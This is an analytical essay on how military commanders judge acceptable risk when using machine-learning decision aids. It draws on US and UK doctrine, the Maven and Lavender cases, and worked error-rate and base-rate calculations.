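# Human judgement and acceptable risk when commanders use AI-assisted military systems

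## How commanders take risk, and what machine-learning aids change

Armed forces expect their commanders to take some risks deliberately, refuse others, and answer for the results. Commanders have always done this with incomplete information, much of it second-hand, such as a scout's report, a map of uncertain age, or a staff officer's guess about the enemy. Over the past decade, some of that information has begun to come from machine-learning software, which derives its rules from example data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such programs pick out vehicles in drone footage, merge intelligence from many sensors, and propose which unit should attack which target. They are fast, but they also fail in ways that are hard to foresee, so a commander who acts on their output takes a somewhat unfamiliar kind of risk.

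For the familiar kind, armies have doctrine, the official written guidance on how a force fights. The US services publish much of theirs.

### Mission command and prudent risk

Under mission command, a superior sets the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. The idea comes from the German *Auftragstaktik*, which Prussian reformers developed after Napoleon beat their army at Jena. They had realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. American officers worked in a similar way long before they had a name for it. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's war resources, but left the plan of campaign to Sherman.

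Delegation of this sort pushes risk-taking down the hierarchy. A captain who has lost radio contact and sees an opening must decide alone whether it is worth the lives that may be lost. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012) accordingly listed "accept prudent risk" among its six principles, and defined prudent risk as deliberate exposure to possible injury or loss when the commander judges that the outcome for the mission justifies it. Because the exposure must be deliberate, a danger that nobody noticed is not a prudent risk, even if things turn out well.

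The Army replaced that manual seven years later. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) attributed the revision to lessons learned since 2012, including that "mission command" had come to mean several different things. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) calls the principle "risk acceptance" and keeps most of its substance. Both editions contrast sound risk-taking with gambling, but the definition of gambling changed. In the 2012 edition, it meant that a commander staked a whole action on a single event without considering what would happen to the force if the event went otherwise. The 2019 edition defines it as risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome.

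Under that newer wording, attacking on a software recommendation could count as a gamble if the commander has no idea how often such recommendations are right, even when the staff has planned everything else carefully.

Doctrine warns just as strongly against excessive caution. The U.S. Army warned in 2019 that waiting for perfect intelligence can increase risk or cause commanders to miss the chance to act. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) gives an example from Bosnia. In March 1994 Bosnian Serb artillery shelled French peacekeepers near Bihac, and two NATO aircraft arrived within minutes of the call for help. The UN Secretary-General's representative then spent hours looking for a political solution before authorising a strike. By the time approval came, bad weather, communications problems and difficulty in finding the targets again had ruined the mission, and many French soldiers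 had been injured. Advocates of faster decision aids have cases like this in mind, although the delay at Bihac was political and better software would not have shortened it.

The Air Force kept the older phrase, "accept prudent risk", and judges prudence by the potential gain, so a minor risk may be unacceptable if the reward is of doubtful value, and an extreme risk may be tolerable if the objective is vital. It also excludes some missions, including nuclear operations, from decentralised risk-taking.

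The 2012 Army manual is obsolete. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026), dated 20 April, lists the service's 2023 publication as current doctrine. The evidence that the Army's 2019 manual and its 2021 manual on risk management are still current is weaker. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Intelligence and Security Doctrine*, an unofficial index, shows no successor to either, but its keepers caution that some of the documents may not be the latest versions.

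### The procedure for managing risk

To judge whether an outcome is worth the risk, commanders need a way to estimate that risk. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021) sets out a five-step method. A commander could use it, for example, when a supply convoy has to cross a town after heavy rain.

1. Identify the hazards. The staff look for conditions that could cause harm: a slippery road, a crowded market, an enemy who plants roadside bombs.
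2. Assess the hazards. They estimate how likely each one is to lead to harm and how bad the harm would be, and combine the two into a level of risk.
3. Develop controls and make risk decisions. A control is an action that removes a hazard or reduces its risk, such as leaving before the market opens. The commander then decides whether to accept the residual risk, meaning whatever risk remains once the controls are in place.
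4. Implement controls. Leaders turn the controls into orders, briefings and rehearsals.
5. Supervise and evaluate. They check that the drivers follow the controls and that the controls work, and they record what they learned.

Four principles govern the steps. Units must integrate risk management into all phases of an operation, and commanders must make risk decisions at the appropriate level. A leader who cannot bring a risk within the limit set by superiors using the available controls must pass the decision up the chain of command. Nobody should accept an unnecessary risk, which the U.S. Army defines as one that contributes nothing meaningful to the mission or needlessly endangers lives or resources. The process is cyclical and continuous because conditions change. A staff with enough time works through the steps on a standard form, but a sergeant under fire may only have time to go through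 them quickly in their head. Other services have adopted the process. Air Force Special Operations Command's *Tactical Ground Operations Risk Management* (2023) applies it to airmen fighting on the ground and repeats the Army's newer definition of gambling nearly word for word.

Commanders may still order even a high-risk operation when they judge that its benefits outweigh the losses it would cause. That judgement depends heavily on whose losses they count.

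Risk to the mission is the chance of failing to achieve the objective, and risk to the force is the chance of losing one's own people and equipment. Commanders routinely accept more of one to reduce the other. The U.S. Army gives the example of a frontal attack that pins the enemy in place so that other troops can surround them. The attackers take heavier losses so that the operation is more likely to succeed. Army risk management treats risk to civilians as a further hazard for planners to identify and reduce, and the 2021 manual lists "unacceptable collateral damage" among the catastrophic consequences, next to mission failure and death. But civilians have no part in the decision, and a commander can protect soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk, for instance by shelling a house from a distance when a patrol could have gone to see who was inside.

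For that reason, the law of armed conflict sets limits that commanders may not exceed, however valuable the objective. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilian objects or civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, before and during an attack, to verify targets and spare civilians. Taking a risk can therefore be illegal even when the Army would judge that its benefits outweigh its costs.

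### Software that advises

An AI decision-support system is software that uses machine learning to give a commander or staff assessments or recommendations. An autonomous weapon, as US policy defines it, can select and engage targets once someone has activated it, without further action by an operator. With a decision-support system, a person must still decide whether to act on its output, and can ask for another look, choose a different target or do nothing.

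According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the main demand for such systems is at the operational level of war, where commanders must quickly absorb a lot of information and use it to make life-and-death decisions. The systems can sort data, as the US Army's ground station TITAN does when it filters large volumes of sensor data and alerts soldiers to important targets. They can also fuse many sources into one picture, and help with planning by generating possible courses of action for a staff to compare.

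The best-known American system now does all three. Project Maven began at the Pentagon in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the project's successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into a single display. It can identify the unit best placed to strike a target and generate a plan of attack, including the direction of approach and the munitions. Users can request lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it replaced "eight or nine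 systems" that commanders previously had to consult.

The labour saving appears to be very large. A much-repeated comparison from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps sets about 20 people working with Maven against some 2,000 who did similar targeting work during the Iraq war. The comparison does not measure whether the smaller team's targets were as accurate or its checks as thorough. The larger staff presumably spent part of their time checking each other's work.

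The campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 was the largest known test of Maven. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Klare reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air defence targets. That is roughly 340 a day, or one about every four minutes. The count includes any targets that planners found by other means, so it is better evidence of how fast Maven's users worked than of how much the software produced. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, praised the AI tools for helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. Critics blamed over-reliance on AI for civilian deaths, but AI's role in the worst reported case, the strike on a school in Minab, remains unclear.

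### What changes for the person taking the risk

Commanders have always relied on fallible instruments and staffs. Machine-learning software has a few new properties, each of which disrupts a step of ordinary risk management.

A machine-learning aid's outputs are statistical. Given an image of a shape beside a road, a recognition model computes how closely the shape matches patterns extracted from its training examples, and flags a missile launcher if the score is high enough. A high score can still be wrong, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one on the screen. CSET notes that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and data about actual combat are scarce. Reliability also depends on what the system is predicting. Software can closely calculate the flight of a shell because it obeys physical laws. There are no comparably accurate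 models of human behaviour, and no system can remove all the uncertainty from a question such as what the enemy will do. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can also present false information confidently and fabricate reasons for it.

Many of these systems are also opaque. The Army teaches its people to trace a hazard to its root by asking "why" until there is no further logical answer. If a soldier tripped, for example, they would ask why it happened there and why nobody had cleared the path. A commander can similarly ask an intelligence officer where a report came from and how old it is. With a neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, this questioning may fail at the first step because the output depends on a vast number of numerical weights that a reader cannot interpret. Major Wayne Sletten calls this the "Black Box Problem" in a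 2024 thesis, one of a set of officers' papers summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*. Another paper in the set, by Captain Nathanial Catt, recommends systems that operators can query about their reasons. Such explanations would help, provided that they describe what the model actually computed.

One model serving ten headquarters makes the same mistake wherever the same conditions recur, whereas ten analysts would make different mistakes and catch some of each other's. Ten officers agreeing with the model are therefore worth much less than ten independent opinions. A high volume of strikes makes the problem worse. If one recommendation in a hundred were wrong (an invented figure, for illustration) and nobody caught the errors, a force striking 340 targets a day would hit three or four wrong ones daily. A single commander approving a handful of those strikes might never see a failure.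 Only someone counting across the whole force can see the risk, and mission command deliberately leaves many decisions to people who cannot do that.

Shared software may also change who takes the risk. Captain Stephanie Albanese, in another of the Air University papers, fears that once senior commanders see the same data as their forward units, they will rely less on subordinates' initiative, and that mission command will give way to speed and efficiency. Lieutenant Colonel Brough McDonald expects roughly the opposite, because a shared picture lets subordinates act independently without losing track of the wider operation. Both are arguments by serving officers rather than experimental findings. Either outcome seems possible with the same equipment, since a general can use a live display to leave a captain alone or to overrule her.

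Finally, the software changes after people have learned to use it. Since 2017, for example, developers have expanded Maven from a tool for drone video into a system that recommends combat moves, and in late 2024 they added Claude, Anthropic's large language model. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Klare reports that OpenAI and other companies have been recruited to take its place. An officer who had learned one model's weaknesses by experience could not assume that its replacement had the same ones. A new language model may behave very differently from the old one even if the screen looks the same, whereas a replacement rifle of the same pattern shoots much like the last. The Army's principle that risk management should be continuous already implies a fresh assessment after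 such a change. CSET similarly recommends that units using these systems regularly renew their certification and share performance data with the systems' testers.

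## Setting the acceptable level of risk and who may accept it

Before commanders use an AI decision-support system, someone has to decide how often it may be wrong and who may accept that risk. The U.S. Army defines risk tolerance as "the level of risk the responsible commander is willing to accept", and commanders must tell their subordinates what it is. A decision that exceeds this tolerance goes up the chain of command to someone who should have the authority to accept the risk and the resources to reduce it.

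The tolerance for a model's errors has to take a form that people can check, because nobody in a headquarters can see that a model has started to mistake water tanks for missile launchers. The tolerance for an ordinary hazard, such as a flooded road in front of a convoy, can stay rather vague because the hazard is visible to everyone there. Armed forces have tried several checkable forms.

### One misidentified house in the risk matrix

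Army staffs usually combine their estimates of severity and probability in a matrix, and read off the level of risk where the two meet.

| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
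| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose the software labels a house as an enemy command post, but a family lives there. The Army counts death as a catastrophic consequence, so the severity is catastrophic. The staff rate the probability as "seldom", which fits events that usually need several things to go wrong at once. Here the software would have to mislabel the house, an analyst would have to miss the mistake, and the commander would have to approve the strike. Together, the catastrophic severity and "seldom" probability make the risk high.

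As a control, the staff then require an analyst who has not seen the software's label to identify the building from a separate source, such as an hour of drone footage. If the staff judge that this makes the error "unlikely", the residual risk drops to medium. The severity stays the same because a mistaken strike would still kill the family.

The matrix is quick to use and lets a commander compare a software error with a minefield on the same scale. But the Army sets no numerical border between "seldom" and "unlikely", so two careful staffs could rate the same system differently. In *The Application of the U.S. Army RM Process is Broken* (2024), an article published at Fort Leonard Wood, Major Courtney Zimmerman describes the colour ratings on such a matrix as subjective. He would keep the matrix but have specialist staff refine each rating, and he complains that leaders rarely spell out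 the risk to the force or to the mission. An officer in a hurry also has a reason to choose the milder word, because a medium risk may need a less senior signature than a high one.

Under the Army's definition, planners assume that an "unlikely" event will not occur. But in the example that rating depends entirely on the second analyst, and the Army warns that a residual rating holds only if the force carries out the controls. It also warns that people neglect controls after a long run without accidents, and a system that is right nearly every time will produce such a run.

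The matrix can also hide the effect of repetition. Suppose that, after all checks, each recommendation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. An officer who approves a single strike could fairly call an error unlikely. Over 1,000 independent recommendations, however, the chance of at least one error is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). At the pace of the Iran campaign, with one recommendation per target, a force would reach that number in three days. To keep the chance of any error in those 1,000 recommendations to 5%, it would need a system that was wrong only about once in 19,500.

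Army doctrine can account for this if someone counts the recommendations. Its probability ratings take account of exposure, meaning how often and for how long people or equipment meet a hazard, and its example of "likely" is an event that will happen at some point in about 1,000 exposures. A headquarters that counted all 1,000 recommendations could therefore correctly use the matrix to rate the hazard as catastrophic and likely, which is extremely high risk. The officer with one strike to approve would also have used the matrix correctly in rating the risk as medium.

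The 63% figure also depends on errors being independent, and errors from one shared model often are not. If errors came in batches of ten at the same average rate, the chance of any error in 1,000 recommendations would fall to roughly 10%, but each batch would lead to ten wrong strikes.

### Error ceilings and human benchmarks

A commander could replace vague wording with a maximum error rate, forbidding the use of a targeting aid unless testers had shown that fewer than, say, 1 in 500 of its recommendations were wrong. Subordinates would then know in advance whether they could use it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) similarly requires project teams to define performance targets for the setting in which they will use a system, and to show that it meets them with a degree of confidence that suits the risk of failure. The ministry describes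 this directive, JSP 936, as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

A ceiling on the error rate has to specify which errors count. A system can flag a harmless truck or miss a real launcher, and changing the score at which it raises a flag usually makes one error rarer and the other more common. If the ceiling covers only false alarms, developers can meet it with a system that flags almost nothing, and the missed launchers may kill soldiers. The error rate measured in a test may also not hold under other conditions. Any single figure looks a little arbitrary too, because it is hard to explain why 1 in 500 is tolerable and 1 in 400 is not.

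A comparative standard bases the acceptable level of risk on existing practice, so the machine must do no worse than the people it replaces. The British directive allows a version of this called "Globally At Least Equivalent". A team first considers whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system's overall performance at least matches them.

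This has an obvious appeal. Armies already live with the mistakes of tired analysts, and if those analysts are wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the software in 3, a commander who rejects the software is choosing more dead civilians for the same number of strikes. (The figures are invented, and an army may never have measured the first one, which is a serious practical obstacle to using the standard at all.)

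That argument depends on its last condition, "for the same number of strikes". Suppose a staff produces 20 targets a day and gets 5% of them wrong, or one a day. If software is wrong only 2% of the time but helps the force strike 340 targets a day, it produces about seven wrong targets a day. The software is better by the comparative standard, but people living in the areas being bombed are worse off. An overall comparison can also hide a change in who suffers from the errors. A new system might make fewer mistakes in total but more mistakes about, for example, farmers who carry long tools before dawn.

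### As low as reasonably practicable

Both of those standards let a unit stop once it has reached the required figure, but British safety law requires it to do more if it reasonably can. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* sets out an employer's duty to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and applies it to all defence activities. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, English courts have taken "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer must adopt a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

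For the misidentified house, the staff would list the remaining precautions: another sensor, a longer watch, or a ban on using the software in crowded districts. They would adopt each one unless they could show that its burden was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and they would record their reasons for rejecting any. If changing the settings would halve the errors with no added burden, they would have to do it even if the system already met its target.

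However, ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk. A very dangerous system could pass if every remaining precaution were ruinously expensive, so safety regulators usually also set a level of risk that they will not tolerate, whatever it would cost to reduce it. The ministry also derives the duty from an employer's duty to employees, which gives little guidance about civilians abroad. For those civilians, the nearest equivalent is the duty to take feasible precautions under the law of armed conflict.

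### Who signs for the risk that remains

Some risk remains under any of these standards, and someone has to accept it. The US Defense Department's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), links the seniority of that person to the size of the risk. Engineers rate each hazard on a matrix much like the Army's, and nobody may expose people to a known hazard until the proper authority has accepted the risk. Under the department's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer must accept serious ones, and only the service's acquisition executive can accept high ones. Representatives of the future users must also agree to serious and high risks.

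According to that standard, engineers probably cannot estimate a software function's failure probability from past data. They therefore also sort software by how much control it has over a hazard, and do the most rigorous work on the software with the most control. Software that only informs an operator's decision generally ranks near the bottom, which may be too low for a target recommendation that a busy officer is inclined to believe.

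Britain similarly requires more senior approval for AI projects with higher ethical risks. Under JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's main branches can approve projects rated minor or moderate, while major ones go to a defence-wide body such as the ministry's investment committee. Severe or critical ones go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. When a system moves from developers to an operational organisation, the responsible officer there must understand and accept the risk of using it. If the system then behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it pending a review.

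An arrangement like this makes a named person responsible for each risk and stops a junior manager from quietly accepting a grave one. But Britain sets the approval level by the residual risk, which assumes that the controls are in place and working as intended. A team that overestimates its controls will therefore send the decision to someone too junior. Senior approval of a system for service also comes long before a commander considers a particular target, so it cannot replace the commander's own risk tolerance for the operation, which may need to be much lower.

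### Lavender

The best-known allegation that an army chose an error rate and then acted on it concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) cites six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected and found that it was 90% accurate. The army then approved its use on a large scale. Officers said they no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence for junior suspects, and one said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each, enough to confirm that the target was a man.

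At its peak, by this account, the software marked 37,000 people. One in ten of those would be 3,700, and the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* also estimates that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified if the reported rate is right. The exact number is unreliable. One senior officer told Abraham that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. A lower threshold includes people with weaker evidence against them, so accuracy measured in a sample at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at another. Abraham also describes the 90% inconsistently, first as accuracy about "affiliation with Hamas" and elsewhere as if the remaining 10% were people outside its military wing. The difference matters a great deal because Hamas also employed police and civil servants in the territory.

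Some of the officers defended the method. One thought it was worth an analyst's time to verify senior commanders as targets, but not junior fighters. Another said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". His comparison is reasonable, but it is only an impression without an error rate for the older manual process.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a reply to the *Guardian*. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. Abraham's sources had also alleged that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.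 In a later response to the *New York Times*, the IDF denied ever approving a strike aimed solely at one commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people.

Outside observers have not resolved the conflict between the two accounts. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, tries to reconcile them and observes that the Israeli army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four Israeli digital tools relied on approximations and faulty data. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the army valued speed over accuracy but cautions that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

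Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, wrote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They say this only in a footnote, relying on 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin. If they are right, responsibility moves from hurried operators to the people who chose the threshold. The press would also have been broadly correct that someone in authority decided how much doubt was tolerable, which is the most important point here.

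Every army tolerates some mistaken strikes, so tolerating an error rate is not scandalous in itself. According to the officers, the army tested the software once, removed checks because of the result, and then changed the threshold on which that result depended. If their account is accurate, that order of events should worry other forces. Designers could have locked the threshold so that officers whose superiors were shouting for more targets could not change it.

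### Delay as a risk: the 2026 US strategy

The standards described so far focus on the danger that the machine is wrong. In a memorandum dated 9 January, however, Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, was issued by the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself. Hegseth did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how far a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

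Hegseth's instructions require officials to report every month on how quickly they deploy systems in the department's seven leading projects, one of which develops AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out strikes. Suppliers should be able to put their latest models into military use within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also ordered the removal of "blockers" to a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which suggests that he counted testing rules among the blockers, though the order could also mean removing obstacles to testing.

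Delay in adopting AI also carries risks. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth wants officials to treat barriers to AI development as operational risks rather than as mere bureaucratic inconveniences. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* connects this to deterrence, since a military that adopts AI slowly may lose some of its power to deter rivals who are building it into their own forces. Waiting can also harm people, as the French peacekeepers at Bihac found, and a risk matrix that lists only the hazards of using a tool leaves out that harm. Some faults also appear only when soldiers use a system, and the strategy calls for their feedback within days.

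Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department judges success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact" and intends to base future funding largely on usage and impact. But neither usage nor impact is an error rate, so a targeting aid could score well on both while mislabelling houses, especially if nobody counted the errors afterwards.

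The broader problem is that Hegseth ranked delay as a worse risk than imperfection for an entire department. That may well be true of software that schedules truck repairs, but for software that nominates targets it depends on the mission, the enemy and who lives nearby, and Army doctrine leaves that judgement to the responsible commander. The ranking could still affect the commander's choice indirectly, because a model that changes every month leaves little time to gather evidence about its errors.

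British policy also calls for adoption "at pace", and the cover note to JSP 936 states that many of its supporting tools are unfinished. The British and American policies differ more clearly on what to do when the evidence falls short. JSP 936 rules out AI wherever weaknesses in assurance present too much risk, while the American strategy has no equivalent sentence.

### Whether a commander can accept risk for civilians

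The risks Hegseth compares also fall on different people. Delay mainly endangers American troops and the people they protect, while mislabelling a house endangers the family inside it.

Commanders routinely accept risk on behalf of their troops. This is justified partly because many soldiers volunteered, but conscripts did not, so the justification cannot rest on consent alone. Soldiers also train for danger, carry weapons, and belong to an organisation that owes them care and has to explain their deaths at home. None of this applies to a civilian on the other side, who probably gains nothing from the mission and has no way to object to how much risk the commander accepts.

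A commander may sometimes lawfully impose a risk on civilians without their consent. The law permits an attack that will probably harm some of them, within the limits of proportionality and feasible precautions, though proportionality is harder to judge when the target itself is in doubt. It is misleading to call this accepting a risk on the civilians' behalf, because that implies an authority the commander does not have. A colonel can decide that her own battalion will advance without waiting for full reconnaissance, but she cannot waive the checks that the law requires to protect civilians.

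Philosophers disagree about how much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that soldiers must accept some additional risk. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, writing in 2005 about Israel's fight against terrorism, gave the lives of a state's own soldiers priority over those of civilians in territory the state does not control. Walzer would disagree with them about cases such as sending a patrol to check a house before a strike. But gathering an hour of drone footage usually takes time without risking soldiers' lives, so it is hard to see how either view could justify skipping it merely to keep up the rate of strikes.

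The Army's matrix is poorly suited to this question. Its catastrophic consequences include "unacceptable collateral damage", so staff must decide what is unacceptable before they can assign the rating meant to inform the decision. It also gives each hazard a single level of risk, regardless of who would die. The British directive at least requires teams to identify everyone a system may affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and to assess the effects on each group. A commander could do the same for an operation by setting a separate tolerance for civilian harm, below the legal limit, and reserving decisions about it for a headquarters senior enough to see the total number of strikes.

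## Finding out how often the system is wrong, and when

A limit on errors is of little use to a commander who cannot tell whether the software stays within it. A single accuracy figure is not enough to tell, because it depends on what the testers counted as an error, where they ran the test and how rare the targets were. The same program can look excellent or nearly worthless as those conditions change.

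### Where errors enter

In the Lieber Institute's *Assuming Risk* (2022), Major Timothy McCullough, a US Army lawyer, sorts errors by where they arise. Input errors come from wrong or missing data. If someone codes a school bus as an armoured personnel carrier, every later calculation that uses the entry repeats the mistake, and fewer people see it because one system handles all the data. Processing errors arise in the model's calculations, sometimes after a software update meant to fix something else. Output errors happen when people interpret the result, for instance when an officer drops a well-founded doubt because the system shows a high percentage.

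A test of one layer can miss faults in another. Engineers might find a model nearly perfect when they test it on correctly coded data, but in use it would still recommend bombing the school bus if the bus had been miscoded. McCullough therefore wants a person or a separate program, outside the targeting system, to compare samples of the raw data with how the system coded them. He also wants units to measure error rates by comparing outputs with what was really there, and to show the source material beside each output so that an officer can check it on the spot. The law expects commanders to decide in good faith, meaning honestly and on the information reasonably available to them. McCullough thinks a commander who ignores signs of error and cites an old test does not meet that standard.

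Before any of these checks, someone has to establish what the system is for. CSET advises commanders to ask how well defined its scope is, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how operators will understand what it shows them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) explains that testers can thoroughly check a program that works out which areas a sniper can see from a given point, but not an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and drafts plans. With so many different tasks, a good result on one is weak evidence about the next. The data can also be uneven, because a single sensor may flood the system with reports from one area while units with poor radios barely appear, and the display may not show the imbalance.

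Software can perform its task correctly and still contribute to a disaster. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the October 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Project Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew the arm off a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. If this account is accurate, a test of vehicle detection would have scored the event as a success, because there was a vehicle. Detecting it could not establish whether the people inside were hostile.

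### Rare targets and false alarms

How much false alarms matter depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything the software examines.

Suppose a force searches an area containing 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles.

| | Launchers | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
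| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. A vendor could still truthfully call the software 95% accurate, because it classified 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. By the same measure, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common launchers are in the area, even if the software performs identically. In a depot where half the vehicles were launchers, about 95% of its flags would be right. If the search area held only 10 launchers instead of 100, fewer than 2% would be. If testers use equal numbers of launchers and trucks to avoid photographing thousands of trucks, the share of correct flags will be much higher in the test than in the search.

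A commander should ask for the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, then ask the intelligence staff how many launchers they expect in the area. With these figures, the commander can estimate what share of the system's flags are right. The staff's number may be poor, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a lower one. Alternatively, staff can check a sample of flags and count how many were right, as Israeli officers reportedly did with Lavender. This directly measures the share of correct flags, the figure that matters most to the people who could be bombed. However, it doesn't measure misses, and staff have to repeat it when someone changes the threshold for flagging.

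Busy officers are unlikely to do this arithmetic in their heads. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) pointed out in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* that people tend to judge probability by how easily examples come to mind, and that most cannot combine even two conditional probabilities. They concluded that machines should estimate the probabilities while people decide what each outcome is worth. A machine should certainly do the multiplication, but its answer depends on the accuracy of the base rate it starts from, and somebody has to notice when launchers were far more common in the training data than they are in the valley. DeWees and colleagues accept that people are better at spotting unrepresentative data.

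### How much a second check adds

One way to reduce the 495 false alarms is to check every flag again. Suppose an analyst with the same error rates as the system independently judges all 585 flagged vehicles. The analyst confirms 81 of the 90 launchers and about 25 of the 495 other vehicles, so about 77% of the confirmed flags are right. But the force now misses 19 launchers instead of 10.

Independence means that the analyst is no more likely to be wrong about a vehicle because the software was wrong about it. That condition is hard to meet. If both rely on the same blurred photograph, or on a report from the same mistaken informant, the analyst may confirm every false alarm, which would leave the share of correct flags at 15%. Even if only a tenth of the software's false alarms also fool the analyst, and the analyst handles the rest as before, the share of correct flags drops from 77% to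 53%. If half of them do, it drops to 24%.

Staffs can measure how often two checkers make the same mistake by giving both a set of vehicles known to be harmless and counting how often both flag the same one. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of the vehicles and their errors are independent, this should happen about once in 400 vehicles. If it happens once in 50, the second signature on the target folder is worth much less than it seems. The most promising second checks use a different kind of evidence, such as intercepted radio traffic to confirm a photograph, because a tarpaulin that makes a vehicle hard to identify in a photograph does not affect a radio receiver.

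### What a clean test can prove

A developer might report that a system made no errors in 300 trials. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. By the usual convention, testers can then be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, but they cannot rule out a rate of 0.9%.

When a test produces no errors, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence. Testers therefore need about 1,500 error-free trials to support an upper limit of 1 error in 500. Keeping the chance of any error in 1,000 recommendations to 5% requires an error rate of 1 in 19,500, which takes more than 58,000 error-free trials to support. A single error in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

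Those calculations assume that each trial is a separate piece of evidence. Three hundred frames of the same truck, filmed on one afternoon, are closer to one trial than to 300. If testers instead picked 300 vehicles at random from the search area, only about three would be launchers, so even with a perfect score the testers would learn almost nothing about how often the system misses launchers. If they divided the trials equally among five conditions, such as desert, forest, snow, city and night, 60 trials without an error in one condition would still be consistent with an error rate of about 5% there.

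Public evidence about Maven falls far short of this standard. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the name "Maven" covers the whole Pentagon programme, including automated target recognition, and not just the Maven Smart System platform. A recognition score therefore does not measure the quality of the platform's recommendations. The recognition scores are also old, and developers have had years to improve the models since. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for the first algorithm, a week into combat trials. Press reports in 2024 put Maven at about 60% in tests of identifying objects, against 84% for human analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Neither Maven figure separates misses from false alarms.

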